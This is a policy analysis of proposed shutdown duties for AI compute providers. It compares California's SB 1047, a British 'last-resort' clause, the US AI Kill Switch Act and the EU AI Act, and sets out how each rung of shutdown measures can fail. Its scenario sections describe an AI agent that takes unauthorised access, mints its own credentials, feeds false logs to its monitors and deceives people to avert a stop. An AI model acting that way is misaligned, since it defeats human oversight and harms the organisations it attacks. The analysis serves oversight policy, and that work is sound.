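# Should Compute Providers Have to Keep a Shutdown Capability for AI? Lessons from Wiretap Mandates, Internet Shutdowns and Intermediary Liability

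## What is a compute provider, and what can it switch off?

A compute provider is a business that supplies computing power to others. It may be a cloud company, a specialist that rents out AI chips, or the operator of a data centre where other firms keep their machines. AI developers rely on these providers because few companies can build enough hardware for leading models on their own. Training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Inference, in which the trained model produces answers or actions, needs chips for as long as the service lasts. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would occupy about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days.

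Hardware in that quantity is hard to hide, and a small number of companies hold most of it. Several lawmakers and researchers have therefore proposed a shutdown duty, a legal requirement to keep the means of stopping AI systems in an emergency. The emergency might be a large cyberattack run with AI, or a loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately direct or stop a system. Whether a shutdown duty is a good idea depends partly on what these companies can already switch off and how much they know about what they are switching off.

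### Four kinds of provider

Large cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud run the machines, the network between them and the software that divides them among customers. A customer can rent part of one computer for an hour or reserve thousands of chips for months. Some of these companies also host trained AI models, so customers can send requests to a model without managing any machines.

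Companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, do much the same with a narrower range of products. They rent out chips in large blocks, often as whole servers, and may lease space in someone else's building.

A data centre landlord supplies space, electricity, cooling and network connections. The tenants own the computers and choose what runs on them. The landlord has the keys to the building and control of the electrical breakers, but has no login to anything inside the racks.

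Some AI developers run their own machines. Heim and colleagues count them as compute providers too, so that a company could not escape the rules by describing its usage as internal. But a duty on the provider is attractive because it puts a second company between the developer and the hardware, which is missing when the developer is its own provider.

These kinds overlap in practice. Meta operates its own data centres and also rents from CoreWeave. An AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools, usually involves a model on one firm's servers and a controlling program on another's (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*), so stopping one leaves the other running.

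### The ways to stop a workload

A workload is whatever a customer runs on a provider's machines, such as a training run or a service that answers users. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single switch turns off a powerful AI system, because companies can turn off individual servers but strong systems run across many of them. Providers instead have four different tools.

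**Revoking credentials or an account.** Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a person or program use a service. Whoever runs the account system can cancel them in seconds for one key, one user or an entire company. This works well on a platform that hosts models, because every answer needs a new request. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four grades of response for such platforms: slowing a customer's requests, suspending that customer, retiring one version of a model, and closing the whole platform. Revocation is less effective on rented machines, because cancelling a key generally blocks new commands but leaves servers the customer has already started running until somebody stops them. Closing a whole account also takes down everything else the customer kept there, which may include a payroll database or a hospital's booking system.

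A provider can **stop a customer's virtual machines or jobs** without the customer's help, because its control software runs underneath the customer's. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, so that several customers can share one physical server. A job is a task that a customer has queued on a cluster of servers. If the customer rents whole servers, the provider can usually power them off remotely instead.

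*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) measured how fast such control software can act. When electricity grid partners sent an AI cluster a surprise emergency request, the cluster cut its power use by about 30% within 40 seconds. In further trials, it cut 40% in roughly a minute while protecting its most important jobs. The software slowed or postponed jobs rather than killing them, and it relied on labels that marked which jobs mattered. The result supports the claim that an operator can act across a cluster in under a minute, but it is not evidence that an operator could identify a dangerous job that nobody had labelled.

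What else stops depends on the workload. The chips in a large training run are synchronized, so halting a fraction of them normally stalls the whole run, and the developer loses only the work since the last saved copy. During inference, many copies of the model answer requests in parallel, and any the operator misses keep running. In both cases the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, remain on disk, and whoever holds them can start again on other machines.

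A cloud company can cut one customer's machines off from the network within seconds or minutes by changing software settings. A landlord or telecoms carrier can disconnect a cable, but this may also take other tenants offline. Cutting the network takes a public AI service offline and separates an agent from the websites and tools it was using. It would do little to a training run, which Heim and colleagues expect to exchange little data with the outside world. To stop a training run, the operator has to cut the links between the servers themselves. Perez adds that a program that loses one tool may retry, use another or take a different route, so a partial cut can fail. A major advantage of cutting the network is that the machines stay on, which preserves their memory and logs for investigators.

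**Cutting the power.** Staff on site can switch off a server, a rack or a hall in minutes. Cutting power to a whole building is harder, because engineers design data centres to keep running when the grid fails. *Real-time EMT Modeling and Control Coordination of AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a simulated drop in grid voltage. In a data centre without its own generator, the supporting equipment tripped but batteries kept the computers running. With a generator on site, nothing tripped. Running without the grid is not unusual. During a heatwave in the summer of 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) calls cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop".

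Fully cutting a site's power therefore means disconnecting the backup supply as well, which affects every tenant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes unplugging particular chips or servers from unplugging the whole site, and for this reason recommends against housing AI and other important computing together. Sudden power loss can also corrupt the logs that investigators would need.

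The kinds of provider differ a good deal in which of these tools they hold:

| Provider | Accounts | Machines and jobs | Network | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | Any customer's | Any customer's | One customer or a whole site | Single server up to whole site, if it runs the building |
| Specialist chip renter | Any customer's | Any customer's, often as whole servers | One customer or a whole cluster | Its servers; the building may be a landlord's |
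| Data centre landlord | None, only entry to the building | None | Only connections it supplies | Rack, hall or building |
| AI developer on its own machines | Its staff's and users' | Its own | Its own | As for a large cloud company |

No tool in the table can undo what a system has already done elsewhere, such as sending emails or making payments. The table also leaves out machines owned by anyone not listed in it. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the suspension of cloud accounts as deployable today, but notes that customers can move to providers in less regulated countries and that suspension doesn't reach a company's own on-site computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as fairly simple while a system remains inside data centres and much harder once it has spread, for example to personal computers.

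### What a provider can and cannot see

Switching something off requires no understanding of it. Choosing the right thing to switch off does, and here providers are much weaker.

Heim and colleagues sorted the information that providers hold by how close it comes to the customer's work. Furthest from it are names, billing addresses, payment cards and internet addresses, which every provider collects and a determined customer can falsify. Next come billing records of which chips the customer rented and for how many hours. These are hard to fake because they come from the provider's own meters. Providers also monitor power use and the volume of traffic between servers to keep their equipment healthy, and some record how hard each chip is working. By design, providers do not normally inspect the customer's code, data or model, and they promise this in their contracts.

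A provider can still learn a fair amount from the outer layers. Tens of thousands of chips under steady load, with heavy traffic among them and little to the outside, look like a large training run. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which software using only such technical readings told apart workloads from ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy. They caution that the experimenters had mostly generated the workloads themselves, on a narrow range of hardware, and that nobody was trying to disguise anything. They also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Cutting that customer off by mistake would presumably be worse.

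A provider that recognises large-scale inference still cannot tell from these readings whether the model is booking flights or breaking into a bank. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that cutting off a customer is "highly feasible" and already common, but that cutting off a particular model is impossible without direct access to the customer's code or data. A provider ordered to stop a named model would therefore have to work out which account was running it, and on which of its thousands of servers. Companies that host models could comply more easily because they know which model is handling each request.

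Confidential computing further limits what a provider can see. It runs code and data in a protected area of the chip, called a "trusted execution environment", which hides them even from the company that owns the machine. Nvidia built the feature into the H100, and cloud companies increasingly offer it. A provider legally compelled to look inside a customer's machine may then find nothing readable. It can still count the chips and hours used. It can also still turn the machine off, because the technique protects secrecy and integrity but doesn't guarantee that the service stays up. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further development, a customer could use the same hardware to prove one fact about a workload, such as that it had passed a safety test, without revealing the rest.

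### Capability, duty and order

People discussing an AI "kill switch" often conflate three things. A shutdown capability is the technical and organisational means to stop a workload, cut off a customer or shut down a facility. A shutdown duty is a legal requirement to keep that capability, even if nobody ever uses it. A shutdown order is an instruction from a public authority to use the capability.

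Providers already have a shutdown capability, for routine reasons. The June 2026 version of AWS's customer agreement lets the company suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably finds a security risk, a serious breach or an unpaid bill. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta lets CoreWeave limit or suspend service for emergency maintenance, to protect its network, or because a government demand requires it.

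AWS's terms make it easier for the company to switch off a customer for a government than to disclose that customer's content. AWS promises to disclose content only where the law or a binding order makes that necessary, but it may close an account immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities". CoreWeave must, where the law allows, warn Meta as soon as possible so that Meta can seek a remedy before a suspension. That protection is sensible in a commercial dispute but could delay a shutdown in an emergency.

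All of these clauses give the provider a right that it may use or ignore. They do not oblige it to have staff available at all hours who can stop a job across thousands of servers, to rehearse doing so, or to keep the right if a large customer negotiates it out of the contract. A legal duty to maintain a shutdown capability would add those requirements, but such a duty hardly exists at present. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stop requirements in seven, none of which covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. Bills to change this have failed or remain pending, including California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, and the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026.

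The power to order a shutdown is separate from the capability to carry one out and from any duty to maintain that capability. A legislature could require providers to maintain a shutdown capability but let them decide when to use it. It could also empower an official to give orders to companies that have made no preparations. Today the legal authority is often missing. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system had to be stopped tomorrow by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do it both swiftly and lawfully, although someone at the site could presumably switch off the power. The evidence in Perez's review of 1,213 incidents of AI harm is more mixed. No one stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible in principle, cases such as fraud and deepfakes mostly had no one with clear legal authority, while cases with robots, vehicles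 and autonomous agents mostly lacked the technical means. Two language models classified the incidents, so the proportions are rough, but they suggest that a duty to keep equipment ready would address only part of the problem.

### Where shutdown fits among the provider's roles

Much of the current debate uses terms from Heim and colleagues, who argued that compute providers could serve as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, as banks do in the fight against money laundering. They proposed four roles for providers. A *securer* protects models and data from theft and sabotage. A *record keeper* retains information on who used how much computing power. A *verifier* checks customers' identities and whether their activity matches what they have declared, an idea drawn from banks' know-your-customer rules. An *enforcer* limits or cuts off computing power for customers who break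 the rules.

Shutdown is the most extreme action a provider can take as an enforcer. Most of the enforcement that Heim and colleagues describe comes earlier or is milder, such as refusing chips to a developer without the required approval, slowing a suspicious workload or reducing a customer's allocation. Only one of their examples resembles the emergency that lawmakers have in mind, which is disabling a system that behaves uncontrollably, like a computer worm. An enforcer also needs the other roles, because without records it cannot find the customer, and without verification it has little basis of its own for acting. Heim and colleagues nevertheless want to keep verification and enforcement distinct, partly because the reason to act may come from elsewhere, such as police intelligence. The provider is then acting on somebody else's judgement, so how the instruction reaches it matters as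 much as its ability to shut the system down.

The same position gives a provider power over the state. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how governments could lose control of military AI, describes how a provider's four roles could work against a government. A record keeper may become the only source of facts that officials cannot check, and an enforcer may refuse a disputed command. A government that relies on a provider to stop AI systems may well be running its own AI systems on that provider's machines.

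Other industries have faced comparable demands. Phone companies have had to build in wiretapping, internet carriers have been ordered to shut down whole networks, and online platforms have had to answer for what their users post. Their experience bears on two questions about a shutdown duty. The first is whether it would work, meaning that a provider could find the right machines and stop them before the AI system had done its damage or moved elsewhere. The second is whether it would be safe, since whoever gains control of the switch, by law, error or theft, can also use it on everyone else who depends on those machines.

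## Who has proposed a shutdown duty, and what would it require?

Members of California's legislature, the British Parliament and the US Congress have each tried to write a shutdown duty into law. California's legislature passed one in 2024 as part of SB 1047, a larger AI safety bill, but the governor vetoed the bill. In 2026 a group of British MPs, followed by three members of the House of Lords, proposed a stricter version as an amendment to a cyber security bill. That July two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead requires stop buttons on certain products and lets officials take AI models off the market.

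Only the EU Act was law in early December 2026, and it does not oblige compute providers to keep a shutdown capability.

| | SB 1047, cluster section | British "last-resort" clause | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Operators of very large computing clusters | Data centre operators, and companies that deploy AI on a large scale | Companies that sell access to the most expensive AI systems and earn at least $500 million a year from them | Makers of high-risk AI systems; makers of general-purpose models |
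| What they must build | Means to shut down everything a customer uses to train or run models | Shutdown equipment, a secure channel to the minister, regular exercises | Means to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down | A stop button or similar, on high-risk systems only |
| What triggers an order | No power to give one | An AI-related compromise of important systems that poses a catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" | For general-purpose models, a breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk |
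| Who decides | The operator | Secretary of State | Secretary of Homeland Security | The person overseeing the system; for models, the European Commission |
| Review | None specific to shutdown | Report to Parliament within seven days; High Court in some cases | Petition to the Secretary, then a federal appeals court | EU or national courts |
| Maximum penalty | $50,000 for a first violation, $10 million for a related series | Two years in prison, a fine, or both | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an order | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
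| Position in December 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | Opposed by the government; no duty in force | Pending | In force, with staggered dates |

The British column follows the version in the Lords, which is stricter than the MPs' original.

### California's rule for computing clusters

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have applied mainly to AI developers. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million, would have needed the ability to halt the training and every copy of the model under their control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

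A separate section of the bill covered computing clusters, which it defined as sets of machines on a fast network that could be used to train AI and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. That is roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, so only the biggest installations would have qualified. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model of the size the bill regulated, the cluster's operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the machines for, assess whether it meant to train such a model, and keep records for seven years. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

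This item fits what a provider can see, because a provider can shut down a customer without knowing which model the customer is running. The operator would still have had to distinguish the machines running models from those running other work, such as payroll.

The section also gave no official the power to order a shutdown. It did not list any circumstances in which an operator had to use its shutdown capability, so an operator could have complied by keeping the capability and never using it. It set no time limit beyond "promptly" and required no rehearsals. The fines were small for companies of this size.

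Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a risky setting. He did not criticise the cluster section, so the veto is weak evidence of how a duty on compute providers alone would fare. But his complaint about size also applies to that section. A customer who rented a few hundred chips to run a stolen model would not have come near the threshold for training a large one, so the operator would not have been required to be able to shut that customer down.

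A year later Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, including some cases of loss of control. It dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models and the section on computing clusters.

### The British clause

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates Britain's general cyber security rules, the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, and extends them to more businesses, including data centres. By early June 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had proposed a new clause 12. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven co-signatories: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’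 to shut down rogue AI systems* gave the idea its popular name, "kill switch", but Sobel called the measures "last-resort powers".

The clause would have worked in two stages. Ministers would have had permission, though no obligation, to make regulations letting the Secretary of State, the responsible cabinet minister, direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. If they made such regulations, they would have had to impose preparations on the operators of data centres that train, deploy or run AI. Operators would have had to:

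- install the technical infrastructure needed to comply with a direction;
- provide a secure communication channel for the Secretary of State to use;
- hold regular emergency exercises, to check that they could receive a direction safely and carry it out;
- after a shutdown, report on the incident and put measures in place against a repeat before reopening.

None of the American or European texts requires rehearsals or an order channel, the path for delivering a shutdown order to a provider and for staff to check it and carry it out. Sobel's clause left the difficult details to the regulations, such as how an engineer on the night shift would tell a genuine direction from a forged one.

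To give a direction, the Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of network or information systems covered by the Bill, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defined a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

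That is a high bar, and the definition in Sobel's text also covered only AI systems that were available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to operators of essential services. An unreleased model that escaped during a developer's tests, or one that a criminal gang had built for its own use, could have caused a catastrophe without meeting that definition.

The Secretary of State would have had seven days after a direction to give Parliament the reasons, and would then have had to take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The clause also let the High Court confirm, vary or cancel ministers' actions and order compensation. On a close reading, though, an operator could have used this court process only if ministers closed its premises or turned off its systems themselves. Ministers could have gained that further power for cases where they reasonably believed that an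 operator had broken the preparation rules or might be about to. An operator that received an ordinary direction to shut down would have had to rely on judicial review, the general procedure for challenging official decisions, in which compensation is rare.

### From the Commons to the government's own clause

MPs debated the clause on 16 June 2026, along with many others. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Sobel's argument that the government can regulate data centres on British soil. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, described who runs them, citing the competition regulator's estimate that AWS and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. She also noted that the US government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to one of Anthropic's models. A British shutdown order would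 often go to an American company, which might be under orders from Washington at the same time.

The Commons did not add the clause to the Bill. In August Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised version in the Lords with the crossbencher Baroness Kidron and the Conservative Baroness Harding. Their text, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), placed the preparation duties on AI providers as well as data centre operators, so a company serving a model to large numbers of people would have needed its own shutdown equipment and exercises. It also closed most of the gap in Sobel's definition by including any AI system run from a data centre, whether or not the public could use it. The minister's power to stop an individual AI system still covered only widely deployed ones, so stopping any other system would have meant directing the data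 centre to shut down.

The peers added prison sentences of up to two years for breaking the preparation rules. That insertion changed the numbering, so the guarantee of written notice and access to the High Court mistakenly referred to the subsection on penalties instead of the one on ministers' powers to intervene. The error would have been easy to correct, but it affected the main protection for the companies concerned.

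Clement-Jones wanted the power to halt a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). But his clause required a compromise to exist already, so the power could not have prevented the first breach. It could still have prevented the worst of an attack, because an intrusion into one hospital's network might have been enough to trigger it if the intrusion threatened to spread.

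Two other amendments addressed the same problem by regulating AI companies. Clement-Jones proposed letting the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set safety standards and require a provider to suspend a system that did not meet them. Kidron, with support from Clement-Jones and Harding, wanted to require the institute's approval before certain AI products could be released. To gain approval, it would have to be shown that the products could not, among other things, evade human oversight or shutdown.

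The UK government rejected the idea of a kill switch for dangerous AI in September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking access to a model there would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to a BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a kill switch would do little to protect the public from systems built in the United States.

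This is a strong argument against relying on the clause to contain a foreign model. A British minister could have shut a data centre in Slough while the same model kept answering requests from Virginia. The argument is less convincing against the rest of the clause, which would also have applied to systems running on machines in Britain. If an agent on a British server were attacking the electricity grid, stopping that server would help even if other copies existed abroad, though how much would depend on how quickly the attack could resume from elsewhere.

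Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, accepted the idea of a kill switch when ITPro asked him, even though his own business might have had to install one. He argued that dependence on foreign suppliers was also part of the problem, because it gave foreign governments and companies a kill switch too. In June, MPs had rejected a proposal for a national strategy on that dependence by 255 votes to 77 (Vaz, 2026, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

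The government was seeking different powers. Amendments from the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would let the Secretary of State tell organisations that run or supply essential activities to stop using, remove or disable a particular supplier's products where these put national security at risk, wherever the supplier is based. Such a direction could presumably make an electricity company drop a dangerous AI service, but the service would keep running for everybody else, and nobody would have to install or rehearse anything in advance. The Secretary of State could also forbid the recipient to reveal that the direction existed, whereas Sobel's clause calls for a prompt public report.

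On 19 October the government proposed a further amendment, this one on AI itself. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation with industry. In the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make developers test their models and penalise those that refuse. These powers would give officials information about a dangerous system that they would need before ordering a shutdown, but not a means of carrying one out.

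Smith expected the last stage for substantive changes, on 26 October, to be the only real chance to scrutinise the amendment. The shutdown clause reached that stage without government support, and the BBC had judged that this would make it unlikely to become law. Even if the clause had passed, it would not have bound any data centre operator until ministers chose to make the regulations.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

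Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House in July 2026. The bill would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the director of CISA, the department's cyber security agency. The Secretary would have to issue a binding rule on shutdown capability within 90 days of enactment. CISA's voluntary technical standards for shutting systems down would be due 90 days after that.

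The bill applies to "covered technology", meaning an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud market prices. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a system, makes it available to others through a hosted service or similar mechanism, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Covered entities would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

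The list does not include stopping a training run. California's cluster section covered both training and running models, but the AI Kill Switch Act concerns systems already developed. The Act may extend to unreleased systems, because a company that qualifies through its public products would have to be able to stop any of its covered technology.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring responses graduated to match the severity and urgency of the risk. These include slowing a system down, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would have to weigh the danger that such measures would disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill is more careful here than the British clause, although it requires the Secretary only to consider graduated responses, not to adopt them.

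Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and conclude that a covered incident had taken place. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
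- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Of the covered incidents, only unintended conduct has to cause harm. Read literally, the definition would include a coding assistant hiding a failed test from the software monitoring it, or changing its own safety restrictions without permission. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out closing a major service over a coding assistant's lapse. Still, the Secretary could act on far weaker grounds than a British minister, who would need a catastrophic risk.

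The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. That exception could cause trouble if an agent escapes its test environment, because the developer's lawyers might argue that it was still part of a structured test. ITPro reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that AI agents escaped test environments and breached other companies.

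A company that receives an order must preserve the model weights and the system's monitoring data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance by audit or inspection. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request does not suspend the order. If the Secretary does not reply within five days, the request is treated as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Until a court intervenes, only the official who gave the order can lift it. The Secretary must report to Congress on each order but has no deadline.

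Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for breaching the provisions on emergency orders. The larger fine would probably deter a company with billions in revenue from defying an order for weeks. It might matter less in the first hours, while the company was deciding whether the order was mistaken.

### Would it cover a compute provider?

A large cloud company that hosts models would probably qualify. It runs the model on its own machines and sells access through a hosted service, which satisfies two of the conditions. The remaining condition is an income threshold of $500 million, and the bill does not explain how to divide customer payments shared between a cloud company and a developer. A smaller host offering the same model could fall below the threshold and be exempt. An order to the developer would then leave that host's copy running, unless the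 developer could withdraw it by contract or technical means.

The bill as drafted would almost certainly not cover a company that only rents out chips. The customer operates the AI system, while the chip company supplies machines rather than access to a model. The company's revenue comes from hardware, even if that hardware runs only AI. A data centre landlord is even further removed. The bill does mention a system's computing power as something to reduce in an emergency, but the company offering the system would have the duty to be able to reduce it.

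As a result, nobody is responsible in one important case. Suppose a firm with modest revenue downloads a powerful model, rents a few thousand chips and loses control of an agent. Under the bill, neither the firm nor the compute provider would have to keep a shutdown capability, and the Secretary could not give either of them an order. The provider could still choose to switch the machines off under its contract.

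The Secretary could narrow this gap when updating the definitions of covered entity and covered technology, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. The factors to consider include how companies make model weights available and whether compliance would overburden small businesses. But a rule that added companies that rent out chips might well face a court challenge, because it would stretch the definition from companies that offer AI systems to companies that supply equipment.

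The bill was still pending in early December 2026. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The European stop button and the power to restrict a model

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. Makers must design these systems so that the person overseeing one can bring it to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The customer using the system decides when to press the button, and pressing it stops only that customer's system.

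The phrase "safe state" covers a problem largely missing from the California and British texts. If a system controls a chemical plant, halting it at the wrong moment could be worse than letting it run, so its makers have to work out in advance how to halt it safely. A compute provider that cuts the power from outside does not know how to do that. The nearest equivalent to "safe state" is the American bill's provision for moving operations to a backup.

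The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2026, it has been able to request that a model's maker restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it, and to fine a maker that does not comply. The Commission may first evaluate the model and discuss remedies with the company. The power is product regulation, closer to recalling a faulty car than to an emergency shutdown, and the maker does not have to install any equipment for it. A company could comply by refusing European customers while running the same model everywhere else. If a model's weights are already public, a recall would have little practical effect on the copies people have downloaded.

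The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay matters little for compute providers, because the stop-button requirement applies to whoever makes the high-risk system and the Commission's power applies to whoever places a model on the market. A cloud company that does either is covered, but one that only rents out computing hardware is not.

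## Could a provider find and stop a dangerous AI system in time?

All of these proposals work only if somebody notices a dangerous system, decides to stop it and carries out the stop before the system has done its damage or moved elsewhere. The stop itself can be quick. A cloud company can cancel a customer's credentials in seconds, and control software has slowed a whole AI cluster within a minute. Noticing and deciding take much longer, and a law requiring compute providers to keep shutdown equipment does little to help anyone notice a dangerous system.

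*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, identifies three assumptions behind the advice to switch off a dangerous AI system: people identify the danger in time, the danger sits in components they can reach, and stopping those components does not create a worse hazard. These conditions can hold for a system with clear boundaries and a well-tested stopping procedure, but they tend to fail when an AI process runs across several organisations, or when other people and programs have already acted on its output. Stopping one component may then leave the wider process running.

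### Six responses and how each one fails

The most detailed account of how a stop might unfold in the United States comes from a Brown University paper by Colgan and colleagues. It arranges the possible responses to a loss of control as a ladder, from precise, cheap measures at the bottom to the bluntest and costliest at the top.

| Rung | Response | Who would act | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
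| 1 | Monitoring | Developer, or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network cut-off, or cancelling credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or keys that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has itself been compromised; a court order takes time |
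| 5 | Forced network cut-off | Internet carriers, exchanges where networks meet, data centre landlord | Many private firms have to act, one missed connection can defeat the effort, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cutting grid power | Electricity company, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses machines outside the US |

Cutting grid power becomes relevant only when every earlier measure has failed, and the paper gives four reasons why that might happen. The developer may refuse to act because of commercial or legal worries, or it may be unable to act. The agent may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people involved may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

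A capable system could cause all four failures itself by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise order a stop, or by feeding them false data. Because the same deception could defeat several of the six rungs, multiplying their chances of failure together as if they were independent would understate the risk.

Even without deception, it is hard to agree on when a loss of control has become an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that AI companies' published safety frameworks set no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs are. The British clause and the AI Kill Switch Act would each supply a legal threshold,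 but an official would still need evidence that a particular event had crossed it.

### An agent on leased machines

Colgan and colleagues are mainly concerned with emergencies in the middle range, such as an agent that is dangerous enough to need stopping but not dangerous enough to make people quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles. They suggest people might do so if civilisation were threatened.

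A developer licenses one of its most advanced models to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. Throughout, it sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring detects none of this.

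The developer cannot shut this model down because it does not control the copy. Cancelling the agent's credentials fails because nobody has a complete list of them. But the machines are in a building with a known operator, and someone is billed for them. An operator that knew which machines the agent was running on could stop it by shutting them down, without finding any of the stolen credentials.

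The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover this case, because the firm would fall below the Act's income threshold and the developer has nothing to switch off. A duty on compute providers would fill that gap, but it would not shorten the weeks before anyone noticed. Identity checks would not have helped either, because the customer was genuine and its billing account was in order.

### Why cutting grid power may not stop a data centre

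Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut a data centre's electricity could fail today. These include difficulty working out where the agent is physically running, backup power on site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

The paper cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Many sites can also switch almost simultaneously, as about 60 data centres did in July 2024 after a fault on a power line in northern Virginia. That switch removed roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid.

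The US government relies on data centres' ability to run on their own generators. During the 2026 heatwave, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their generators so that residents would have more grid power for air conditioning, Hale reported. If an electricity company disconnected a site to stop an AI system, the same generators would start, and operators commonly store enough fuel to run them for a day or more.

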